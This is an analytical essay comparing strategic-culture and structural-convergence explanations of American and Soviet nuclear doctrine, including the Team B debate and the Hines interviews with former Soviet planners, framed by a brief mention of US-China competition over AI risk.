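# Strategic culture and convergence in American and Soviet nuclear doctrine, and what they predict about AI risk

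## The two theories and how to test them

Strategic culture and structural convergence are rival explanations of how the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for nuclear war. *Strategic culture* means a state's inherited beliefs, emotional responses and habits concerning the use of force. Analysts who use the idea think these shape strategy independently of material conditions, so Soviet officers would have planned for nuclear war in a recognisably Soviet way whatever the Americans did. *Structural convergence* means that rival states grow alike because they face the same technology and competitive pressure. The argument started in the 1970s among American defence analysts, who had to guess how Moscow would behave in a nuclear crisis. It has since resumed over whether the United States and China will handle the risks of advanced AI in distinct national ways or end up with much the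 same policies because they compete over the same technology.

### The rivalry and its vocabulary

The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The Americans stayed far ahead until well into the 1960s, though for years they overestimated Soviet forces. The historian Kyle Balzer describes this mistake in *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022). In 1955 American intelligence analysts expected nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, and in 1957 they expected 1,000 long-range delivery vehicles by the middle of 1961. Spy planes and satellites gradually revealed a small and primitive force instead. By the early 1960s American officials were highly confident that they could destroy it in a single surprise attack. By the early 1970s Soviet long-range missiles outnumbered the American ones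 and could carry much more, and the two sides had reached *parity*, a rough equality between strategic nuclear forces.

"Strategic" weapons here are those that can reach the other side's homeland. Both countries put them on three kinds of carrier. Intercontinental missiles launched from underground silos arrive in about half an hour and can be very accurate, but the enemy knows where the silos are. Bombers take hours, but commanders can call them back. Submarines are the hardest to find, though for most of the Cold War their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy a hardened silo.

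A disarming *first strike* aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. A *second strike* is retaliation with whatever survives. Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov (2018), in *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, give the usual reasoning behind deterrence, which is that nobody will try to conquer a state whose nuclear weapons would survive the attempt, because the attacker could be annihilated. *Mutual vulnerability* exists when each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Balzer dates a secure Soviet second-strike force to the mid-1960s at the earliest.

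Planners on both sides had to choose targets and timing. *Counterforce* targeting aims at the enemy's weapons and command posts rather than cities and industry. *Pre-emption* means striking first because the enemy seems about to strike, and *launch under attack* means firing after detecting an enemy launch but before the warheads land. *War-fighting* means preparing to use nuclear weapons for military advantage, and not only to punish, if deterrence fails. Much of the debate over Soviet doctrine was about whether Moscow had chosen war-fighting while Washington had settled for mutual vulnerability.

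### Strategic culture, weaker and stronger

Jack Snyder introduced the term *strategic culture* to nuclear strategy while he was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In the mid-1970s, American officials were drawing up *limited nuclear options*, plans for strikes with few weapons that were meant to stop a war before it became an all-out exchange. These plans could work only if the opponent noticed the restraint and returned it, and Snyder warned in *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977) that Soviet leaders might do neither.

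He defined strategic culture as the ideas, "conditioned emotional responses" and habits of behaviour concerning nuclear strategy that members of a national strategic community acquire through instruction or imitation and share with one another. The theory depends on that instruction and imitation. A Soviet major in 1977 had not commanded troops when Germany invaded in June 1941, but his teachers had, and he learned his trade from them. A belief can outlive the conditions in which it made sense because a profession keeps teaching it. If beliefs always changed with circumstances, circumstances alone would explain them and there would be no need to invoke culture.

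Snyder found the sources of the Soviet outlook in history, institutions and politics. The influence of history was visible in exploratory arms talks in the mid-1950s. Balzer writes that Soviet officials worried about a second German invasion, this time with nuclear artillery, while the Americans worried about a nuclear Pearl Harbor. Institutions also differed, as serving officers wrote Soviet doctrine and the armed forces had their own organisational interests in its content. In the United States, civilians at places like RAND, many of them economists, developed much of the theory of limited war and nuclear bargaining.

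Snyder attached three caveats. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Even deep beliefs could change slowly as technology and other conditions changed. And doctrine was only one influence on what Soviet leaders would do in a crisis, when immediate temptations and constraints might also matter. The last is a significant concession, because a Soviet leader could hold every belief Snyder ascribed to him and still decide not to escalate because it looked suicidal.

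Colin Gray, a British-born strategist at the Hudson Institute, made the stronger case. In *Nuclear Strategy and National Style*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, Gray (1981) argued that Washington had built its forces and negotiated its treaties with "a substantially fictional Soviet Union" in mind. In his account, the real Soviet Union had no concept of strategic stability like the American one, entered arms talks to gain an advantage, and would fight a nuclear war as "war pure and simple", without trying to bargain during it. He attributed these differences to the two countries' experience. The Soviet Union was a continental power that had fought a first-class enemy on its own soil within living memory and nearly lost. The United States was in effect an island, run by lawyers and elected politicians who had never faced anything similar.

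Snyder had treated circumstances as a separate force that might override culture. Gray left less room for that, because he thought people see their circumstances through their culture. He wrote in 1981 that strategic truth is "culture specific", since what deters Soviet leaders depends on what they fear. In *Out of the Wilderness* (2006), he described culture's principal function as "to make sense of the world for us". He also denied that nuclear weapons had revolutionised statecraft. He thought the great break in modern history was political and came with the Russian Revolution in 1917, whereas a believer in structural convergence would put it in 1945.

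Gray recommended that the United States prepare to limit the damage to its own territory in a nuclear war, with both offensive weapons and defences, and his reading of Soviet thought was the main support for that advice. This is a reason to check his reading against Soviet records, which he did not have, though it does not make the reading wrong.

### Convergence, by pressure and by learning

The classic statement of the opposing view is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that because no authority stands above states to protect them, each must look after itself, and a state that falls behind militarily risks defeat. States therefore copy what works, and competition makes them alike. His example was the Prussian general staff, which the other continental powers and Japan imitated after Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. These countries had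 little in common in their histories or political systems. States can converge in this way without liking or understanding their rivals, as long as leaders notice who is winning or those who fail to notice lose.

In later work, Waltz limited this claim for nuclear weapons. He argued that once a state can retaliate after any attack, more weapons add little to its safety, and it need not match its rival missile for missile. The pressure to converge should therefore be strong until both sides have a secure second-strike force and much weaker afterwards. The structural theory predicts that both superpowers will acquire such a force, but its predictions are much less definite about how many more warheads they will build, which other explanations could help explain.

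Rivals can also grow alike through *learning*, when ideas pass between them or they go through the same experience. This differs from convergence under pressure alone. Joseph Nye, in *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), distinguished simple learning, in which a government changes its methods but keeps its goals, from complex learning, in which new knowledge makes it reconsider its goals. He looked for shared knowledge in areas including the destructiveness of the weapons, the danger of losing control over them, and the stability of the arms race. The direct line between Washington and Moscow is a simple example. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a faster link.

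Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the theory of arms control from its origins. American strategists and scientists developed the theory around 1960, arguing that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely while remaining enemies. Brooks and colleagues recall that some of this work took place in a study group that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences convened in the summer of 1960. Members of the group brought the theory into the Kennedy administration, and Soviet scientists heard it from them at private conferences. Adler claims that Soviet officials later negotiated in terms that Americans had invented.

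Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, believed in both kinds of convergence. He described an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side's weapons provoked the other's, and according to Balzer he also hoped that American strategic thought would persuade the Kremlin to copy the American posture. Gray thought this hope was a product of American culture. He listed several beliefs that had misled Washington, including that other cultures would soon come to share American ideas and that Soviet leaders could be "educated". If he was right, much of what Americans took for Soviet learning was wishful thinking. Adler's account therefore depends on Soviet evidence of who heard the idea, when, and what they did with it.

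### Explanations from inside the state

Some features of both arsenals may come from armed services defending their budgets and weapons manufacturers seeking orders, and owe little to national beliefs or to the rival. James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, had complained at RAND in the 1960s that the action-reaction model was "half-baked" because it left out what bureaucracies and budgets would allow. Until 1960 the Soviet Ground Forces, which focused on land war in Europe, controlled the country's long-range missiles. Graham Allison, then a doctoral student working with RAND, argued that this was why the Soviet Union fell behind in intercontinental missiles. The defence industry later had similar power over what the country built.

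Balzer uses these examples to support the case for national styles, but his essay also shows why the explanations are hard to separate. He gives at least three reasons for the small Soviet missile force of the early 1960s: a land power's habit of focusing on its own borders, which is cultural; a weak economy, which is a material constraint; and the dominance of the Ground Forces, which is bureaucratic. Any of them could have produced the same small force.

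Later events distinguish the explanations better. A new service, the Strategic Rocket Forces, took over the Soviet missiles in 1960, and within about a decade the Soviet force outnumbered the American one. If an inherited indifference to intercontinental war had been the main cause, the change of organisation should have made less difference. Bureaucracy, growing capacity and the pressure of American superiority all fit the timing better. The Soviet emphasis on air defence looks more like a cultural trait. Moscow spent more on air defences than on strategic offensive forces from 1945 to the early 1960s, and it continued to spend heavily on air defences for the rest of the Cold War. But a country facing a large fleet of American bombers also had an ordinary reason to want them.

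### Can a culture explain anything?

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China, made the most damaging criticism of the early work in the mid-1990s. He said that Gray and others had defined culture to include both ideas and behaviour. An analyst would observe that the Soviet Union built heavy missiles, infer a culture that favoured war-fighting, and then use that culture to explain the missiles. No evidence could count against such an account. Johnston also objected that these writers had combined technology, geography, ideology and past behaviour into a single concept, although each might explain a strategic choice by itself, or even lead to a different choice from the others.

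In *Strategic culture as context*, Gray (1999) admitted that his early work could look "perilously tautological" and had probably overstated the cultural argument. But he still rejected the demand for a theory that separates culture from behaviour, comparing anyone who wants one to a doctor who thinks that people have separable bodies and minds. He argued that no strategic act is free of culture, because everyone who makes strategy grew up and trained somewhere. In this view, culture is a context that gives acts their meaning, and the scholar's job is to interpret behaviour more than to predict it.

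Gray's own example shows the drawback of his approach. Britain, traditionally a sea power, raised a huge army to fight on the continent in the First World War. Gray says culture explains why that role felt so foreign to the British, but not why they took it on. Yet a planner in Washington in 1977 wanted to know why Moscow chose one course over another, and anyone with a rival now wants to know the same.

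Johnston's reply to Gray, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), was milder than the quarrel suggests. He wrote that both men considered strategic cultures critical to explaining how groups think and act on questions of force, and agreed that these cultures do not simply reflect the balance of power. Poore's *What is the context* (2003) identified a contradiction in Gray's position. Gray said that all behaviour is cultural, but he also treated culture as one influence among several, letting geography and other outside factors push states into uncultural choices. Poore's remedy was to keep the first claim and treat material facts as having no meaning outside the cultures that interpret them. This is consistent, but he accepts that it is also a tautology. It cannot be tested against convergence, because any convergence would count as cultural too.

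Gray's 1981 argument is easier to test than his 1999 one because it makes claims that could turn out false. He said outright that Soviet leaders would treat nuclear war as war and not as bargaining, and that they did not share the American approach to deterrence. The political scientist Michael Desch, whom Gray quotes with some irritation, judged the Cold War writing on culture "largely discredited" but gave it credit for making clear predictions. Declassified plans and interviews with Soviet planners can now settle some of those predictions.

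Snyder, whose report started the work on strategic culture, later grew wary of it. He titled a later essay on the subject "Caveat Emptor" (Snyder 1990, in *The Concept of Strategic Culture*), and Johnston took him to be dissociating himself from the school that had formed around his report. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine went further, advising policymakers and strategists to avoid the concept for "another generation or two".

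*Caveat Emptor* (Johnston 2023), which borrows its title from Snyder, is the most useful recent review of the debate. It sorts the research into four generations. The writers of the 1970s and 1980s explained too much with culture. A second group, also in the 1980s, treated culture as language that leaders use to justify force and disguise their strategy, not as a cause of that strategy. In the 1990s, a third group defined culture more narrowly as ideas and compared it with other explanations. Work since 2000 also covers smaller states and armed groups and allows for cultures that change, but Johnston thinks it mixes too many approaches.

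Johnston's own method starts from three subjects on which any strategic culture must include beliefs: how common conflict is in human affairs, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. Two countries can hold the same beliefs, so a researcher can find that rivals share a strategic culture. Gray's approach nearly rules out that result because it assigns each nation its own style. Johnston also lists reasons why a culture might exist and still not explain what a state does. Standing procedures, domestic opposition, a leader's personality or the adversary's moves may keep the state from acting on it. The culture may also change, or several may compete inside one country, as he thinks they do in China.

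Johnston does see one clear benefit in the idea, which is that it guards against mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks as you do. That assumption helped produce the imaginary Soviet bomber fleet of 1955. But he calls the opposite error "maximum difference imaging", which means turning the other side into a stereotype and overlooking what the two have in common. He thinks relations between the United States and China are especially prone to it.

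### Four levels of comparison

Many of the contrasts drawn between American and Soviet doctrine came from comparing different kinds of evidence, and four kinds should be kept apart. *Declared doctrine* is what a government says in public about when and how it would use its weapons. *Military writing* is what officers tell one another in journals, textbooks and lectures. *War plans* are the secret targeting and launch plans that military units train to carry out. *Forces* are the weapons themselves, including their accuracy, readiness and ability to survive an attack.

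Politicians in both countries talked about catastrophe and officers in both countries wrote about targets, so comparing one country's politicians with the other's officers does not reveal a national difference. In the 1960s McNamara publicly described American strategy as the ability to destroy, in retaliation, at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. *Military Strategy*, a 1962 textbook by a group of Soviet officers under Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, explained how to fight a nuclear war and win it. Comparing these two sources makes the Americans look focused on deterrence and the Soviets on fighting. The opposite comparison makes the Americans look like the war-fighters, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly warned in speeches that nuclear war would ruin everyone, while the American war plan of the same years listed airfields and missile sites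 to destroy.

In work with colleagues, Linton Brooks, an American ambassador, credits the Russian scholar Alexei Arbatov with finding that the two countries understand strategic stability differently, would pursue different military objectives if deterrence failed, and care to different degrees about how their forces look to the other side. These differences in thinking may well be real, but they do not establish that the war plans differed accordingly.

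The theories make different predictions at each level.

| Level | Strategic culture | Structural convergence | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared doctrine | Differs along lines that predate nuclear weapons | A weak guide; may differ, since words cost little | One side takes up the other's terms after contact |
| Military writing | The strongest and longest-lasting differences | Similar problems and solutions once forces are similar | Changes after officers or advisers meet a new idea or share a crisis |
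| War plans | Differ in targets, timing and restraint even at parity | Similar targets and launch timing at parity | Change when leaders accept a new view of what war would do |
| Forces | Composition follows national tradition, even if totals match | Similar totals and similar means of surviving attack | Limits and designs follow ideas that both sides have discussed |

An explanation based on domestic politics is most relevant to the last row. It predicts that the mix of weapons will depend on the power of particular military services and factories, and will shift as they gain or lose it.

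Similarities and differences between the two doctrines do not settle much until the analyst knows the circumstances. In 1960 the superpowers had very different forces, economies and neighbours, so structural convergence also predicts that their plans would differ, and a contrast from that year is poor evidence for culture. The same contrast in 1980, after a decade of parity, is much better evidence, provided that geography and alliances do not account for it. The timing of changes in doctrine also helps to distinguish the explanations. If structural pressure alone drives doctrine, it should change when the balance of forces or the technology changes. If states learn, the change should follow an identifiable source of the lesson, such as a conference or a frightening crisis. Culture predicts delay, with officers defending old methods well after the reasons for them have gone.

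The best test would be a reversal in the balance of conventional forces. Suppose one side has long relied on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker, and it then becomes the stronger side. If the two sides also swap doctrines, they were responding to their positions. If each side keeps its old doctrine, Snyder and Gray have the better explanation.

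## Did Soviet leaders believe they could fight and win a nuclear war?

In the late 1970s several American analysts argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. This was the boldest claim about how the two countries' doctrines differed, and it is a good test of strategic culture because each side could by then destroy the other. A government that still expected to win must have got the idea from something other than the balance of forces. From 1990, former Soviet officers, weapons designers and party officials discussed the question with an American interviewer. Their testimony contradicts the strong form of the claim and supports part of a more cautious one.

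### The case for a Soviet belief in victory

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, made this claim famous in July 1977 with an essay in *Commentary* magazine, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". The essay, quoted in Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), argued that the Soviets did not expect "mutual suicide" and thought that the better-prepared country with the superior strategy "could win and emerge a viable society". Pipes saw this as part of a larger plan. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes* (1986), he said that the Soviet Union was striving for global hegemony by political, economic and military means. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported his forecast that the Soviets would overtake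 the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

Pipes had already put the argument to the government in secret. In 1976 some members of a presidential advisory board thought the official intelligence estimates of Soviet strategic forces were too complacent. George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed to let a panel of more sceptical outsiders write a rival estimate from the same classified data. Pipes led the panel, which became known as Team B and included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. Team B wrote in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the Soviet leadership had been divided at times in the 1960s but now seemed to have concluded that "nuclear war could be fought and won".

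Team B complained that the official estimators relied on "hard" data from technical collection, such as missile counts, and interpreted it in American terms. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and Team B thought that mirror imaging had led the estimators to assume Soviet leaders did too. The panel gave more weight to Soviet military doctrine, which it read as aiming to win the war and predominate afterwards. It also pointed out that Moscow was expanding its civil defences, hardening its command posts and communications, and adding missiles at a pace that seemed to go well beyond what deterrence required. Team B implied that a government would not pay for all this if it expected nobody to survive.

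Team B was less consistent about how much it had established. In one passage it accused the official estimators of ignoring the "possibility" that the Russians seriously believed they could win if deterrence failed. In another it presented this as the leadership's settled belief. It also said it was describing what the Soviets were striving for, without trying to assess their chances of success. That leaves a gap in the argument, because most armies are under orders to strive for victory whether or not they expect it.

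Two specialists published more guarded versions in 1978. In *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, Ermarth (1978) wrote that both elites had agreed for a generation that an unlimited nuclear war would be a disaster of immense proportions, but that they drew different conclusions from this. The aim of American doctrine was to deter war by threatening catastrophic damage, and the condition of the United States after a war was at best a lesser concern. Soviet doctrine required the armed forces to improve the country's chances of surviving and in some meaningful way defeating its main enemy. Soviet planners thought that this effort would also help to deter war.

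Ermarth explained the Soviet position mainly by ideology. The Communist Party claimed to represent the direction of history, and its claim to rule would look weak if an accident of technology could destroy socialism along with everything else. Defenders of the doctrine also warned that disbelief in survival would make the armed forces defeatist and slack. The Soviets debated the question at the beginning and end of Nikita Khrushchev's time in power, with Khrushchev on both sides, and concluded that they had to believe in some form of victory. Ermarth did not find this irrational, since a state facing a powerful enemy could hardly renounce its duty to survive. He thought Soviet leaders "possibly" believed they could win under favourable conditions but might also believe they could lose.

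In the article, Ermarth also suspected that the human cost of nuclear war was more real to Russians than to Americans because of what they had suffered in the twentieth century. But the same suffering can support the opposite conclusion. Eric Graben, an analyst at Los Alamos National Laboratory, observed in *Superpower Nuclear Minimalism in the Post-Cold War Era* (1992) that the Soviet Union had survived about 20 million casualties in the Second World War, so a loss of this size might not be enough to deter it. He added that surviving such losses over four years did not mean that a state could survive them in a few days. This ambiguity is a problem for cultural explanations in general, because analysts can know that Russians remembered the war without knowing which lesson they took from it.

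Benjamin Lambeth of RAND also gave a guarded answer in *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine* (1978), which he presented to a seminar at Harvard. He wrote that Soviet doctrine held some recognisable form of victory to be "theoretically attainable" through initiative, surprise and shock. He described two ways Americans read that doctrine. Some thought that the Soviets meant what they said, and that the missile build-up showed it. Others thought that soldiers wrote the doctrine for soldiers, that the civilians in the Politburo accepted mutual deterrence, and that bureaucratic momentum explained the weapons. Lambeth leaned towards the first view but thought both were partly right. He considered doctrine a good guide to how Soviet leaders understood the requirements of deterrence and the duties of the armed forces if it failed, but warned that treating it as a master plan could be dangerously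 misleading.

### Garthoff's objections

Raymond Garthoff, who had taken part in the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, judged in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had turned out to be wrong. The errors always exaggerated the threat. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also described a relentless build-up that the civilian economy would not restrain, when Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and would not increase it for nine years. Garthoff accepted that the civil defence programme was large, but he called it ineffective.

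His best argument compared the Soviet build-up, which Team B and others had called unprecedented, with an earlier American one. From 1968 to 1972 the Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers. In the five years before that, the United States had added 1,060. If the Soviet build-up showed a belief in victory, then the American one did too. The United States also did not fall behind when Pipes had predicted it would. In 1980 it still had more strategic warheads ready for use, about 9,200 to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

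Garthoff could also cite Soviet military writing. In 1961 the CIA had secret issues of *Military Thought*, the General Staff's theoretical journal, from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for it. The officers writing there disagreed over whether a general war would be a long ground campaign or a short exchange decided mainly by the first nuclear strikes. An American estimate based on this material concluded that Soviet leaders did not regard general war as desirable. An officer who writes about how to win a war may well think his country should avoid it, and we cannot tell from military literature whether his political superiors expect to win.

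The intelligence agencies could not settle the question either. The official estimate of December 1976 stated that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States after a war, but it did not say whether they thought this was realistic. The State Department's analysts argued that Soviet leaders did not regard winning or surviving such a war as a practical objective, while the armed services' intelligence branches argued that they did. Garthoff later wrote that intelligence could never have resolved the debate, and that it still could not be fully resolved. He added that no evidence had emerged that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win. Most of the relevant Soviet archives were closed, so this lack of evidence means less than he suggests, and interviews were the obvious way to learn more.

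### The interviews with Soviet planners

John Hines commanded a company of American troops in Germany during the Cold War and later worked in Washington as an analyst of Soviet forces. Some of his colleagues there were far more certain about Soviet intentions than he thought the evidence allowed. In 1990 he began interviewing the people who had made Soviet nuclear policy. He and his colleagues did the research for BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Defense Department's office for comparing American and foreign military power, sponsored the work. Hines also used the interviews in his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh.

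*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) prints records of conversations with 22 people from the Soviet side and seven former or serving American officials. The Soviet group included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988; Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Central Committee department that oversaw the defence industry; Iurii Mozzhorin, who had directed the leading missile research institute for 30 years; and Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear and conventional war for military intelligence. The most important witness was General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its secret three-volume work on strategy.

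Hines tried to ask everyone the same questions, to see them alone and to keep each person's answers from the others. At first, many officials were afraid to be alone with a foreigner and came in groups, so he talked politely to the group and made separate appointments. With some he needed several meetings over three or four years before they said anything useful. He went back to nearly everyone who contributed. He also chose people from rival organisations, whose interests would bias their recollections in different ways.

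Hines also compared the interviews with two written sources from the period. The Voroshilov lectures are teaching material from the Soviet General Staff Academy. An Afghan colonel who studied there from 1973 to 1975 copied them down, largely word for word, and gave them to the US government in 1981. The second source was the journal *Military Thought*, most issues of which stayed classified until the Soviet Union broke up. Hines found the interviews largely consistent with both. The comparison is useful because both sources were written for Soviet officers, and their writers had no reason to reassure an American. But neither source contains the war plans themselves, and Hines tried repeatedly to see Soviet defence and party records from after 1960 without success.

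He admitted the usual weaknesses of memory, including self-promotion and loyalty to one's old institution, but his evidence has others. He used his own years of experience as one of the main checks on what people told him, and he counted surprising answers in a witness's favour, though surprise is weak evidence that an answer is true. He depended heavily on Danilevich, whom he called a very important collaborator. By the early 1990s, a retired Soviet general also had little to gain from telling an American visitor that he had once expected to win a nuclear war.

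Marshall, too, was not entirely satisfied with the BDM report's findings. He said so in a memorandum he circulated with it in September 1995, in which he also explained that Hines had left the company before finishing the report. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Marshall was not fully persuaded that defence-industry leaders, rather than the military, had decided how many weapons to build. This bears indirectly on the argument about victory, because if factories were producing missiles mainly to keep their workers and managers busy, the size of the arsenal is poor evidence of what anyone hoped to do with it. If Marshall's doubts were justified, Team B's inference from the build-up is somewhat stronger.

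### What Soviet leaders heard in 1968 and 1972

In June 1968 Mozzhorin briefed a scientific council of the Defence Ministry, with the Defence Minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, present. His institute had modelled a nuclear war with the United States and found that the Soviet Union could not win, whether it retaliated or struck first. A first strike is the most favourable case for the attacker, so this finding is close to a direct answer to the question Pipes raised nine years later. According to a chronology in Hines's thesis, the conclusions were suppressed.

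Mozzhorin had an interest in finding that numbers and surprise could not bring victory, because he wanted the government to spend money on stronger missile silos, while the Defence Ministry preferred to buy more missiles. But the General Staff, which had no stake in his institute's argument, reached an equally bleak result a few years later.

Danilevich described this second study in an interview that Hines taped in September 1992. The General Staff held three exercises in the early 1970s on the consequences of an American first strike. Leonid Brezhnev, the General Secretary, attended the last, in 1972, with Grechko and the Prime Minister, Alexei Kosygin. The briefers told them that an attack with 70 per cent of the American strategic arsenal would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their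 strength. Lethal radiation would cover the European part of the country. Danilevich said that Brezhnev and Kosygin were visibly terrified.

The exercise included three real launches of missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had a button to press. Danilevich, who stood beside Grechko and one place away from Brezhnev, recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was really just an exercise. Danilevich said the political leadership took part in no other exercise involving nuclear weapons from then until 1990.

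Hines cites only Danilevich for this scene, and it reads like a story polished by retelling. The numbers are easier to believe. Graben reports that in 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put Soviet casualties from a large attack on cities and industry at 60 to 100 million. Danilevich's 80 million is in the middle of that range, so if he remembered correctly, Soviet analysts had much the same picture of nuclear war as American ones.

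Danilevich wrote the summary of the 1972 study, but his superiors decided that it would damage morale and never published it. He said that all the results were "buried". Studies of nuclear war in Europe that reached unwelcome conclusions were also suppressed. Later modellers revised their assumptions so that some American warheads would fail to explode or would miss, and fewer would burst at ground level, where they produce the most fallout. This lowered the predicted losses. Danilevich thought the revised models made the General Staff somewhat more willing to contemplate fighting a nuclear war, and that this attitude lasted until the early or middle 1980s.

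The suppression shows that senior people understood the results, because they would have had no reason to hide a report they thought was harmless. It also kept the evidence from many officers below them. A planner who joined the General Staff in 1975 and worked from the revised models could have sincerely believed that the Soviet Union would survive, because his own organisation had given him figures that supported that belief.

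Danilevich's recollections fit this. In the 1992 interview, Hines asked whether the Soviet Union could improve its chances of survival by gaining a nuclear advantage. Danilevich listed areas in which the General Staff thought the Soviet Union was ahead, including the weight its missiles could carry and the protection of its silos. He then said "we thought that we could win a nuclear war" by striking the Americans and using this general superiority. He added that until about 1980 the General Staff accepted that survival was possible, but it gave up the idea when each side had so many warheads that even a successful first strike would leave the enemy enough to destroy the Soviet state.

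This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Hines in March 1990, when he said that the Soviets regarded nuclear use as futile by the middle of the 1970s. The later account is preferable because it was taped, while the earlier one comes from notes, and because it is less flattering to him. Burr and Savranskaya write that nobody in the Soviet leadership believed the official line that survival was possible, which goes further than their best witness did. When Hines asked Danilevich how the Politburo and the General Staff had realised that nuclear weapons had no military use, he said that neither body had ever concluded this, and that they had decided only that the enormous strikes in the earlier plans made no sense.

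The other witnesses were more pessimistic. Akhromeev said that in practice neither side would have won. Tsygichko said that the General Staff understood the scale of the destruction and never developed a working definition of victory. Its planners calculated how much damage they could do to the enemy and hoped that some "pockets" of civilisation would survive in the Soviet Union. Danilevich recalled that in the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line against the United States, up to possible nuclear strikes. The General Staff explained to him what the fallout would do to Cuba, and he changed his position considerably.

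### Shelters, stockpiles and the official belief in victory

Team B was right that the Soviet Union had prepared to survive a nuclear war. Hines's witnesses confirmed that the state had stockpiled food and other supplies and built shelters so that some kind of life could begin again afterward. Marshall told him that in the late 1970s American intelligence also found extensive facilities for protecting the Soviet leadership. Brezhnev's high command kept spending on these preparations even though scientists had pointed out that fallout would destroy whatever life remained.

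Tsygichko thought this spending showed that the political leadership was prepared, in certain circumstances, to enter a nuclear war. Hines, who reports the remark, read the shelters as a sign of pessimism, because leaders who expected to destroy the American force before it could fire would have needed fewer bunkers. He also saw in them a vain hope among Politburo members of saving their own lives and power. Both men may be right, since the leaders could have been prepared to enter a nuclear war without expecting to win it.

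The Soviet Union also looked for ways to limit the damage to itself. Its war planners intended to destroy American missiles and bombers on the ground if they could, and it paid for defences against those that got through. Soviet strategists knew that each side could inflict unacceptable damage on the other, but Danilevich said they never regarded their own vulnerability as desirable. Garthoff had been more optimistic on this point.

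Former officials also admitted that the Soviet Union had sought nuclear superiority, which Garthoff and some other American analysts had doubted. Team B was right about this too, though if the interviews are reliable, it was wrong about the motive. Hines concluded that the leadership wanted superiority mainly for security, because it thought that the nuclear balance was always shifting and that a country that stopped competing would soon fall dangerously behind. Danilevich said Moscow strove for superiority "just as the U.S." did.

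Official doctrine meanwhile still held that victory was possible. Tsygichko told Hines that the state needed this belief for ideological reasons and that it was a "theoretical" concept. Ermarth had inferred much the same in 1978 without access to any of these people. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, had similarly concluded that Soviet generals were not permitted to say they could not win, so they said they would try to come out of a war better than the other side.

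Hines found that the academy lectures reflected a lack of confidence in winning a nuclear war, though they also made clear that Soviet forces trained to fight one if deterrence failed. The lectures matter as evidence because they were given to future Soviet commanders, the people most likely to be taught confidence in victory.

### The American plan

The American counterpart of Soviet military planning is the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which coordinated American nuclear strikes, rather than the theory of deterrence. Burr and Savranskaya summarise the declassified history of the first SIOP, SIOP-62, from the early 1960s.

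SIOP-62 listed 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union and the rest in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. The high command required at least a 75 per cent chance of delivering a weapon to each target, and the planners assigned extra weapons to achieve an average of 85 per cent. The plan's 16 options mostly reflected how much warning the Americans would have. The first launched the bombers and missiles already on alert, and the sixteenth assumed 28 hours to get every force into action. The planners minimised ground bursts in Eastern Europe to reduce fallout there and on nearby allies, and they had instructions to cause no more civil destruction than was militarily necessary. The expected radiation still exceeded the limits that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had set.

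Garthoff counts four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place in 1961 and never more than about 150 heavy bombers in that period. Soviet planners had a cruder scheme than the Americans. According to Hines's chronology, in the early 1960s they intended to use ground bursts against about 80 per cent of their targets to contaminate as much of the United States as possible. Danilevich said that cities were the main targets through the 1960s and 1970s. Soviet plans were therefore mostly for punishment, even though Soviet doctrine called for victory. The United States had a detailed plan for attacking its enemy's whole military system, though it would soon be talking about assured destruction.

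The balance of forces explains this better than culture does. A government with a few vulnerable missiles cannot disarm a much stronger enemy, so it threatens the enemy's cities. Soviet targeting changed as Soviet weapons changed. Danilevich said that after 1975, missiles with several warheads let the Soviets attack more targets at once, and that a first strike would then have been aimed mainly at military targets. They would still have aimed at cities in retaliation, when the American weapons would already have left their bases.

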